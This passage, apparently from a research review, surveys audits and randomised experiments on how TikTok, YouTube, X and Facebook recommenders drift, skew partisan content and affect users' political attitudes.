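A further 32 accounts, also run in September, started with the contested topic alone, but still watched any cooking video that turned up. Here the topics diverged. The paper's main text and its appendix give different counts of topic videos, though both rank the topics in the same order:

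| Topic (8 accounts each) | Topic videos over 15 days, main text | Same, appendix | Uses of the topic's top hashtags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 3 | 1.2 million |
| Vaccination | 126 | 121 | 22.3 million |
| Flat earth | 735 | 472 | 0.6 million |
| US politics | 5,117 | 3,010 | 31.1 million |

Political videos rose to between 60 and 80% of the feed after the first day and stayed there, apart from two brief dips to about 20%. On the other three topics, cooking videos gradually took over the feed, which Pecher and colleagues call a neutralising drift. The model's topic errors were all false positives, so the true number of vaccine videos may be even lower than the table shows.

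Popularity can't be the whole explanation, because vaccine hashtags are nearly as common as political ones, yet the political accounts received about 40 times as many topic videos. TikTok may be holding back subjects that attract misinformation. It blocks some searches on climate change, for example. But the study's design also contributed, because the accounts responded positively to every cooking video. Someone who cares about vaccines but skips cooking videos might get a different feed, so a useful next test would be to run accounts that behave this way.

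The results on stance also give mixed evidence on whether TikTok steers people away from misinformation. Accounts that wanted flat-earth theory debunked received about 8 videos on the topic in 15 days. Nearly all of the flat-earth videos went to accounts that believed the theory, and most of those videos supported it. Anti-vaccine accounts received only about 2 videos on vaccines. So TikTok kept supplying flat-earth misinformation, at least for a few days, but very little anti-vaccine misinformation.

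On US politics, TikTok showed left- and right-leaning accounts similar numbers of videos, mostly aligned with their own side. It showed both groups much more political content, but the balance did not shift over time.

The last four accounts ran in January 2026 and watched both sides of US politics equally. Their feeds leaned against Trump from the start. On a scale from +1 (all videos supporting him) to −1 (all opposing him), the balance moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days. If the scale is linear, the share of political videos opposing him rose from about 85% to 90%.

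Pecher and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-22}$ for this lean, which overstates the evidence because half-hour blocks from the same account are not independent. A rank test that compares four accounts with four others can't produce a p-value below 0.029. The news that January may also explain part of the lean. In the same month, ByteDance handed TikTok's US business to a group of American firms. According to The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026), the US Justice Department says TikTok has since updated its algorithms. Any audit of American feeds from 2024 or 2025 may therefore describe a system no longer in use.

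### Why the audits disagree

In 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, and it later reported that watch time from such recommendations had fallen by half. Ribeiro and colleagues collected their data in mid-2019, while the more reassuring studies of real viewers and counterfactual bots used later data. The early warnings may have been right about an earlier version of YouTube, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that nobody can recreate the old system to check.

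Results differ between platforms even when the audit method is the same. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* compared YouTube, Reddit and Gab, a network popular with the far right, and found that only YouTube promoted extreme content to accounts that had engaged with it.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of drift. According to The Markup, a study by researchers at New York University found that YouTube pushed most users into an increasingly narrow ideological range but did not lead them into extremist rabbit holes. A feed that goes from mixed politics to uniformly centre-right, for example, has narrowed without becoming extreme. Similarly, the political accounts in Pecher and colleagues' study drifted a long way by topic but not at all by stance.

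Counting the studies that implicate a recommender hides differences in what they measured. A *Systematic review* of research on YouTube and problematic content lists seven studies of extremism, six of which implicate the recommender. One of the six used a browser plug-in to record what people watched and reported that 9.2% had watched a video from an extremist channel. Another found that viewers could get from anti-extremist videos to extremist ones in two clicks, which shows only that a route exists.

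The evidence for personalisation is strong under all these definitions. Trained accounts on YouTube and TikTok received much more of the kind of content they had watched, often within a few hours of use. The evidence that recommendations generally push users towards extremes is weak for YouTube after 2019, and on TikTok the results differ between contested topics.

### From exposure to belief

The simulated accounts could not be radicalised, because programs have no beliefs. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues come closest to measuring the beliefs of real viewers. Most of their participants had answered questions about race and gender in 2018, two years before the extension recorded their viewing. Hostility towards women in 2018 strongly predicted watching extreme content in 2020. Their model predicts 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels for people at the bottom of the hostility scale and 383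 minutes for those at the top.

Participants' racial resentment and hostile sexism may not have come before YouTube, since some could have formed those attitudes while watching it in 2016 or 2017, under the older recommender. Their answers were also stable from 2018 to 2020, with a correlation of 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism. But a high correlation only means that people kept roughly the same order, and only 15% of participants watched any alternative videos, so a large change in a few heavy viewers would hardly affect it.

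Experiments can directly test how recommendations affect beliefs by randomly assigning people different ones. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* did this with politically slanted recommendations in a YouTube-style setting and found little short-term change in people's views. This is some reason to doubt that a drifting feed changes minds quickly, but it doesn't show what years of such a feed would do.

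## Findings on which content is amplified

A feed can carry more of one party's videos than the other's, or more angry posts than calm ones, even if it never drifts. Auditors have looked for such imbalances in American political content on TikTok, YouTube and Twitter. They disagree about which side benefits, partly because they use different baselines.

### TikTok before the 2024 election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 27-week audit, from 30 April to 11 November 2024. Each week the researchers set up 21 phones with new TikTok accounts and made them appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. To seed a political preference, nine accounts first watched up to 400 videos from channels that support the Democrats, and nine did the same with Republican channels. The other three, all in Georgia, were not seeded.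 After a day's pause, the seeded accounts spent six days on the For You page. They watched ten videos an hour for up to 10 seconds each, whatever the videos were about, so the seeding was their main signal of political interest.

Bans and lost connections made many runs unusable. Of 567 attempts, 323 met the researchers' standard, and those accounts watched 284,093 recommended videos. The researchers had lowered the standard to 150 videos per account from the 500 in the preregistration, but they paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week and compared equal numbers of videos from each.

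Three language models read the transcripts, which were available for about a quarter of the recommendations, and voted on whether each video was political and whom it supported or attacked. Pro-Republican and anti-Democratic videos counted as Republican-aligned, and the reverse as Democratic-aligned. Each account's score was then

$$s = \text{Republican-aligned share} - \text{Democratic-aligned share}$$

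among its political videos. If TikTok treated the parties alike, the two groups' scores would be mirror images, such as +0.6 and −0.6. The baseline here is the accounts seeded with the other party's videos, and not a chronological feed or TikTok's catalogue.

The two groups' scores differed in size. Republican-seeded accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic-seeded accounts did from theirs, while Democratic-seeded accounts received about 7.5% more from the other side. The gap appeared in all three states. These figures are probably percentage points, because in relative terms the Democratic accounts saw roughly twice as much content from the other side. If so, the two gaps add up to a difference of about 0.19 between the sizes of the scores.

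Nearly all of the extra cross-party content consisted of attacks:

| Type of cross-party video | Democratic-seeded accounts | Republican-seeded accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Attacks the party the account was seeded with | 14.2% | 5.8% |

The labels may slightly exaggerate this. They have no category for left-wing criticism of Democrats, so a video that condemned President Biden's policy on Gaza as too harsh would presumably count as Republican-aligned. Foreign policy was one of the topics on which Democratic-seeded accounts saw the most cross-party content, along with immigration and crime.

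### Whether engagement explains the skew

Ibrahim and colleagues found that popularity alone did not explain why TikTok showed more Republican-aligned videos. They built 48 simulated recommenders that chose videos using only public metrics, such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts, and these produced a much smaller skew than the real feed. The real feed's skew also remained in a regression that controlled for the same kinds of metrics and allowed for correlation between videos shown to the same account.

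The researchers also examined whether cross-party comments could explain the skew. If Democrats often commented on Republican videos, a recommender could learn to show those videos to Democrats. But only 8.5% of the sampled comments on Republican-aligned videos sided with the Democrats, while 12.9% of those on Democratic-aligned videos sided with the Republicans. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from one that would explain the skew.

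TikTok also has data that outsiders lack, most importantly how long each person watches. The researchers therefore calculated that, to explain their results, a hidden Republican advantage in engagement would have to be 9.4 times the largest advantage they found in the public figures.

This comparison covers only likes and comments, and nobody outside TikTok knows whether the gap in watch time is similar in size. Watching was the strongest influence on the feed in Mosnar and colleagues' audit. Total engagement also doesn't show which users were interested in a video. Suppose two videos have the same number of likes, but Democrats watch one to the end because it makes them furious. TikTok would then have a reason to show Democrats that video, and public counts wouldn't reveal it. The tests therefore make popularity an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out that TikTok is responding to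 how particular users engage.

The seeding may also have contributed. The researchers matched channels by followers and likes, yet 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones tended to belong to independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the kind of creator they watch, it may have placed the two sets of accounts in quite different groups. The Republican seed videos also contained somewhat more attacks, although the share of attacks shown to an account during seeding did not predict the share shown to it later.

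An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the accounts encountered 75 Republican-aligned channels and 56 Democratic-aligned ones. The largest Democratic channels were mostly politicians, talk shows and news outlets, while the largest Republican ones included more influencers. Because TikTok's recommender influenced which channels the accounts were shown, this sample is only a rough guide to what was on TikTok.

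Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report that their feeds had moved towards their own side. This only weakly supports the audit, because the questions covered the 12 months from March 2024, which included Donald Trump's victory and return to office, when almost any feed would have carried more about him.

### The amount of politics in the feed

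A partisan skew matters less if a feed contains little politics. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (*Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, 2026) ran about 200 simulated accounts around the same election and collected 217,064 different videos. They measured how much news and politics TikTok showed to accounts with different interests, and did not report a partisan skew. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics received, on average, fewer than 0.3 news videos and about 1.6 other political videos per browsing session. Ordinary users posted far more of the election content than news organisations did.

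The two audits are compatible because one concerns the balance among political videos and the other concerns how many there are. In Ibrahim and colleagues' audit, too, political videos surged after seeding and then became less common, though they remained more common than in unseeded accounts.

Real users report more political content in their feeds than Ge and colleagues' accounts received. In *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues had 366 Americans mark videos in their own feeds between July and September 2023. On average, people considered 16.85% of the videos political, even though it was not an election year. Most of that share comes from a broad definition of politics. Participants called 5.8% of all the videos explicitly political and 9.9% implicitly political, and their reasons included race, gender and social activism as well as elections. When several people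 saw the same video, they agreed on whether it was political in 78% of cases. An auditor's definition of politics can therefore change the amount found by a factor of two or three, even for the same set of recommendations.

### A left-leaning skew on YouTube

Most of the team that ran the TikTok election audit had already found the opposite skew on YouTube. For *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023), they ran 360 accounts between December 2022 and January 2023, on phones in the United Arab Emirates that connected through the United States. They used a catalogue of 11.5 million videos that earlier researchers had sorted into six classes: Far Left, Left, Center, Anti-Woke, Right and Far Right.

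Before the accounts had watched anything, only 3% of homepage recommendations were about news and politics. Of those, 51% were Center, 42% Left and 6% Right. Ibrahim and colleagues call this a left-leaning skew because it differs from the mix of classes in their catalogue. But each video counts once in that mix, regardless of its views. Left videos had the most views of any class, so a recommender that offered new users popular videos would also lean left by this baseline.

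The later stages are harder to explain by popularity. Each account watched 30 videos from one class and then 30 from another, and the researchers counted how many videos from the second class it took for that class to overtake the first in the recommendations and stay ahead. Moving from Far Right to Far Left took 2 videos on average, and moving from Far Left to Far Right took 29. A switch from Right to Left took 1 video, while 30 were not enough for a switch from Left to Right. The Far Right class had more videos and more views than the Far Left, so if popularity were the explanation, the switch to the Far Right should have been faster.

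The team repeated the test on the two extreme classes six months later and again found a stronger pull away from the Far Right, so news events in a single month can't explain the result. To check whether YouTube might be avoiding false stories, they also compared the videos with headlines that fact-checkers had rejected. Very few videos in any class matched. YouTube's 2019 policy against borderline content could still be a cause, because a video can be hateful or conspiratorial without repeating a known false headline.

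The Left class includes late-night talk shows, so comedy may account for some of its pull. Haroon and colleagues had accounts follow YouTube's "up next" suggestions and found that like-minded recommendations grew most for very-right users. YouTube may push harder against the Far Right when the political direction of someone's viewing is changing, but still recommend plenty of right-wing videos when it isn't.

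### Skew and intention

An auditor sees only the feed, and very different causes can produce the same feed, so these results do not establish the companies' politics. TikTok's owner, for example, had an obvious interest in the election because it was lobbying against a ban while the 2024 audit ran, but the audit cannot show whether that interest affected the feed.

A recommender that ranks videos by predicted watch time could show Democrats more attacks on their own party than it shows Republicans on theirs, even with no information about parties. It would tend to do so if Democrats watched attacks on Democrats for 9 seconds on average and Republicans watched attacks on Republicans for 5. An employee who secretly raised the scores of anti-Democratic videos could create the same pattern, as could a policy with another purpose, such as reducing misinformation, if it removed more of one side's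 videos.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared volunteers' values with the X posts they engaged with. According to Stanford University (2026), where some of the research took place, people were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with than with posts they found agreeable. X served more "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger) to self-identified Democrats. The A.V. Club's *X's algorithm effectively ragebaits Democrats* attributes this at least partly to those users replying to posts that outraged them, since X gives replies a lot of weight. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) says the exact reason is unclear.

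TikTok's skew could have a similar origin, though nobody has shown that it does. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the audit couldn't determine whether the asymmetry came from deliberate design, from the system's response to the videos and users on TikTok, or from both. To find out, an investigator would need the ranking code, the company's records of changes to it, or internal messages about why it made them.

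The skew can be harmful even without a proven motive. A Democrat who sees more attacks on Democrats has the same feed whether or not the company intended it. Intent matters for deciding whether the company broke a rule and for predicting whether the skew would persist if users behaved differently.

### Twitter before and after its sale

Huszár and colleagues had a much better baseline for studying Twitter, because they could compare ranked feeds with those of a random group that Twitter had left on the chronological feed. In data from 2020, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied. The study also found that ranking favoured right-leaning news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that ranking amplified extreme groups. Efstratiou and colleagues describe it as one of the largest studies of its kind, with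 about two million users.

Random assignment shows that the ranked feed caused the difference in reach, but not which part of the system was responsible. The gap between parties disappeared when the researchers measured politicians individually.

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter users' ranked and chronological feeds between 11 and 27 February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. The ranked feeds contained more hostility towards political opponents, and users said this made them feel worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected to those in their chronological feeds.

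Ranking by engagement was therefore a poor guide to what these people wanted, at least in politics. But Milli and colleagues warn that a feed built from stated preferences could reinforce echo chambers. Epstein and colleagues' results suggest that engagement and values still conflicted on X in more recent data, although they measured values in general, not the same kinds of political hostility.

Efstratiou and colleagues used Milli and colleagues' data to study which accounts the ranked feed amplified. Because 77% of the original participants were left-leaning, the researchers matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. They classified accounts by who followed them and compared how many participants saw each account in the chronological feed and in the ranked feed.

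| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Different accounts seen by the 376 participants | 22,900 | 11,800 |
| Participants who saw Elon Musk | 94 | 179 |
| Participants who saw the US president's account | 74 | 68 |
| Participants who saw *The New York Times* | 56 | 34 or fewer |

Musk's reach nearly doubled. The Associated Press, CNN and *The Washington Post* dropped out of the ten most widely seen accounts, while right-wing commentators such as Jack Posobiec entered. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning or neutral ones in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. The ranked feed was more right-leaning than the chronological one, but it was also less of an echo chamber because it mixed sources from both sides more.

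The advantage for right-leaning accounts disappeared when the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. The researchers conclude that these accounts probably gained because of how they behaved and whom they attracted, rather than because of their politics as such.

That reading is fair for posting style but may not be for Musk's attention, because he owned the company and chose whom to reply to. If he favoured right-leaning accounts and the recommender then promoted whatever he had touched, controlling for his attention would remove part of the political advantage from the estimate without explaining it away. The data can't separate these cases because Musk's replies weren't assigned at random.

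### A question chosen by Kyrgyz families

Most of these audits concern American politics, but *Empire Amplifier* examined YouTube in Kyrgyzstan. Earlier fieldwork in Bishkek, the capital, had found caregivers who feared that YouTube was teaching their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. To test this concern, the researchers ran searches and simulated children's browsing, and assistants from a university in Bishkek labelled the languages in 10,741 videos.

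YouTube gave priority to Russian videos even when the searches used equal numbers of Kyrgyz and Russian terms, and did so more strongly for terms related to children's interests. In browsing, an account that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to receive fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new account with no history. Results were similar in Bishkek and in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian.

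The second finding is odd, because every other kind of seeding in this report moved the feed towards what the account had watched. One plausible explanation is that YouTube responded more to the cartoons than to their language, and most of the children's videos it could recommend were in Russian. If so, the larger supply of Russian videos might account for much of the result. The audit doesn't establish this, and the researchers point out that state channels, aid projects and popular international creators all post children's videos in Kyrgyz.

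Parents can use the findings whatever the cause. Sharing a device between adults and children, for example, significantly reduced the proportion of Russian results. The researchers also ran the audit in Algeria, expecting that French results might appear there the way Russian ones had. YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran, and the researchers could not interpret this result because they did not know what Algerian families were concerned about.

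### Which results others have repeated

| Result | Platform | Age of the data | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking favours right-leaning accounts | Twitter and X | 2020, 2023 and 2024 | Yes, by several teams using different methods |
| Ranking favours hostile political posts | Twitter | February 2023 | Partly, by related work on X published in 2026 |
| Recommendations lean left | YouTube | December 2022 to January 2023 | Partly, by the same team six months later |
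| Republican-seeded accounts get more from their own side | TikTok | April to November 2024 | No |
| Russian displaces Kyrgyz | YouTube | Published in 2026 | In two places, but only within one study |

The rightward skew on Twitter is the best supported of these results. Efstratiou and colleagues reproduced it after the company changed owners, using a different baseline. They also cite *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, which used 120 simulated accounts during the 2024 campaign and found that right-leaning accounts gained most among posts from accounts the user did not follow. X has since published new ranking code, so these studies are better evidence about its past feed than its current one.

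Nobody can repeat the TikTok election audit on the system it tested. TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November 2024, which ended the data collection, and its US business and algorithms have changed since. A new audit could still test whether the skew arose because TikTok users mostly make and watch videos attacking whoever is in power. The Democrats held the White House in 2024, and the skew consisted largely of attacks on them. If that explanation is right, the same design should now find more attacks on Republicans. Pecher and colleagues' politically balanced accounts received mostly anti-Trump videos in January 2026, but the study had only four such accounts.

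## Randomised experiments on real users' feeds

To measure preference shift, researchers have to give different feeds to similar people and then ask them what they think. Simulated accounts cannot measure it because they have no beliefs, and donated records cannot because they mix changes in the person with changes in the feed.

Let $Y_i(1)$ be person $i$'s opinion after two months with one feed, and $Y_i(0)$ the same person's opinion after two months with another. Nobody can observe both. But if a coin toss decides who gets which feed, the two groups are alike on average beforehand, so

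$$\bar Y_{\text{feed 1}} - \bar Y_{\text{feed 0}}$$

estimates the average of $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. It is only an average. A feed that pushed half its users left and the other half equally far right would score zero.

Outsiders can randomly assign users to different feeds in two ways without the company's help. They can pay people to change a setting on the platform, which tests the platform's own ranking but only allows comparisons between the settings it offers. They can also have people install a browser extension that rearranges the feed, which lets them test almost any ranking.

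### Paying people to switch feeds on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that began in the summer of 2023. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and the researchers assigned each person at random to the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. They offered participants $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and returning for a second survey, which 4,965 people completed after about seven weeks.

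Most participants seem to have kept to their assigned feed. Among those who let an extension record their setting, 89% were on the assigned feed, and 85% of the whole sample said they had used it always or most of the time. The main analysis compares people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, so it slightly understates the effect of using the feed.

Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so random assignment produced two experiments. About half of the 1,206 chronological users switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 algorithmic users switched it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper's main text reports them.

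| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01, not significant |
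| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

25% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 7.4 percentage points more common (1.8 to 13.0).

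Several of these intervals come close to zero, so the combined measure is the strongest evidence. The direction of the effects also fits what people were shown. The extension saved the first 100 posts each person would have seen under each setting, and the algorithm showed more posts from political activists, more conservative posts, and fewer than half as many posts from news organisations.

Neither switch changed people's party identification or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more they disliked the other party than their own. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these loyalties are too stable to change in a few weeks, whereas opinions about a current event change more easily. An experiment that measured only these two outcomes would have found no political effect of X's algorithm.

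The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample is too small to be confident about that. Participants also knew which feed they had, and this may have influenced some answers.

### Why switching the algorithm off changed so little

Seven weeks with the algorithm switched on moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, but seven weeks with it switched off did not move them back. The confidence interval for the combined measure after switching off, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.03 to +0.06. The experiment therefore rules out a reversal of similar size, rather than merely failing to detect one.

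Gauthier and colleagues begin their explanation with whom people follow, using follow lists they collected from 2,387 participants. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The increase was clearest for conservative activists' accounts. People who switched the algorithm off did not change whom they followed.

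Posts from accounts that people began following through the algorithm also appear in their chronological feeds. To check this, the researchers compared only chronological feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had used the algorithmic feed during the study than for those who had not. This comparison measures the recommender's influence on the chronological baseline, which earlier sections treated as a theoretical weakness.

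The follow lists are good evidence about the feed but weaker evidence about opinions. The researchers randomised the feed setting, not the follows, so people may have changed their minds because of posts the algorithm showed them directly. People who chose a chronological feed were also older, better educated and more likely to use X for news than those who didn't. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the sample to remove such differences, but reweighting can't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

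The users on the chronological feed had probably also used the algorithmic feed before, since it was X's default and they had to choose to leave it. A cleaner test would turn the algorithmic feed on and later off for the same people.

### Reordering posts in the browser

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of posts expressing partisan animosity, rather than of a whole algorithm, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The ten-day experiment had 1,256 participants and took place during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They had described the reranking technique for other researchers in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024).

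When a participant opened the For You feed on X's website, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model identified the political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as targets. The server then returned a reordered feed. This process added about three seconds to the initial page load.

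*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that target posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw in the first three days, when nobody's feed was changed. The researchers then pushed these posts far down the feeds of one treatment group, which saw 91% fewer of them than its control group. They inserted extra ones into the feeds of another group, which saw 23% more. They could not search X's catalogue for extra posts, so they took them from other participants' feeds. According to Northeastern University, the team chose not to remove any posts, to avoid concerns about censorship.

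Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer target posts raised the rating by 2.1 degrees (0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered it by 2.5 (−4.79 to −0.17). Short surveys inside the feed showed that anger and sadness also changed, by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants (74%) said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so their expectations are less likely to have influenced the results than in the feed-switching study.

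Both intervals almost touch zero. Oddly, removing nearly all of the target posts had an effect the same size as adding about a quarter more. The added posts always agreed with the participant's own politics, which may have strengthened their effect, but the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could differ severalfold. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the warmth lasted.

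Piccardi and colleagues' result is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' null result on affective polarisation. Switching feeds changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out, whereas the extension targeted only posts that were likely to polarise. Piccardi and colleagues showed that such posts affect feelings, but left open how much X's ranking adds to users' exposure to them compared with a chronological feed.

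### A six-month trial on three platforms

A much larger extension trial began soon after Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, reordered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025. They compared the ordinary feeds with five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

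- move up posts that show qualities such as compassion or curiosity
- do the same and also move down insults and moral outrage
- replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans
- replace political posts with ones that a language model predicts both parties would value
- insert news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum

The five new rankings reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Part of that came from lower ratings of their own party, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' study. Only the ranking that also moved down outrage (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044) had significant effects individually. The trial found no effect on well-being, knowledge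 of the news or support for political violence.

The evidence is modest because the researchers tested ten main outcomes and the polarisation result passed only the 5% threshold. However, all five estimates point in the same direction, and the shorter X experiment makes the result more believable. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but the last survey drew only 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that the rankings affected who dropped out.

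Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If X's own ranking had already maximised time spent, changing it should have reduced that time. The extension recorded only desktop use, so some of the extra time may have shifted from phones. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences of social media, especially those shown added news or stereotype-challenging posts. A company might weigh that against a small fall in hostility.

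The trial probably understates what a platform could achieve with the same rankings. Participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones, and nobody outside the study had a reason to post differently. If a whole platform rewarded calmer posts, politicians and journalists might write more of them.

### The 2020 experiments with Meta

A platform can change feeds on its own servers, so the change applies on every device, and it can measure exactly what people saw. Meta did this with academic researchers during the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. But their political knowledge,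 affective polarisation and positions on issues did not change significantly.

The Meta experiment had the same design as the "switching off" half of the X study and produced the same null result. If people keep following accounts they found through an algorithm, a test that switches the algorithm off can miss the influence it has already had. It is unknown whether this explains the Meta result, because the study did not include people who started on a chronological feed and switched the algorithm on.

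In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the ranked feed but pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Among 23,377 users, these sources made up an average of 36.2% of the feed in the treatment group and 53.7% in the control group. The treatment had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

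Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The six-month extension trial reduced polarisation by less than a quarter of that, so the two results are compatible. The treatments also differ. Explicitly political content made up only 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed, so pushing down like-minded sources mostly moved posts that were not explicitly political. Political and social posts made up 32% of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw.

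Under the terms of the collaboration, the lead academics had the final say on the analysis, took no money from Meta and could publish whatever they found. These terms protected the results from suppression but did not stop the company from changing its ranking while the experiments ran.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the 2020 election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes in their paper. The ranked feed was the control condition in their experiment, so the baseline changed partway through.

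Using a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. At that rate, the ranked feed would carry about 59 untrustworthy items for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had removed 24% of the ranked feed's untrustworthy items throughout the study, the ordinary ranked feed would have carried $59/0.76 \approx 78$, which is 22% fewer than the chronological feed instead of 41% fewer.

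That calculation overstates the correction in one respect, because the drop began nearly halfway through the experiment. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues inferred the cause of the drop from its timing, because Meta has not disclosed exactly when it made most of the changes or what each one did.

Courthouse News reports that the original researchers replied in a letter that *Science* published with the criticism. They had already acknowledged in their 2023 paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

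The objection seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation. It has less effect on the null results on attitudes, which still hold for the feed Facebook ran that autumn but may not apply to its ordinary one. Nyhan and colleagues' comparison is less affected, because both groups used the ranked feed and so received the emergency changes.

Researchers who work without the company still face this problem. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during their study without their knowledge.

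### When the recommender learns from the experiment

A recommender can also change because of the experiment. Luo and colleagues published the clearest example in June 2026. They studied the sleep-reminder campaign described earlier, which raised late-night use of a Chinese short-video platform. The trial ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform assigned 10% of its users to the treatment, and the researchers analysed 100,000 of them alongside 100,000 controls.

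A small intervention had a large estimated effect. The platform stopped boosting the reminder videos for a treated user once one had appeared, so each person received at most one boosted clip, lasting under thirty seconds, in a feed of about 400 videos a day. Many received none, and 18.5% of the treatment group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the controls. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the boost.

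In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, although the effect on total use faded after the sixth. Over those eight weeks, games made up a 3.9% larger share of treated users' recommendations than of the controls', and anime a 2.5% larger share. Books had a 2.4% smaller share and current affairs a 1.3% smaller share. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign generally gained the most.

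Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games, which fits poorly with Luo and colleagues' account that the system learned from people's reactions to the reminders. Perhaps the reminders instead kept people up later, and the system learned what they like to watch late at night. The standard errors are too small because the analysis treats each day of the same user's viewing as independent. The campaign-week effects would remain statistically significant after a correction, but some of the smaller category shifts might not.

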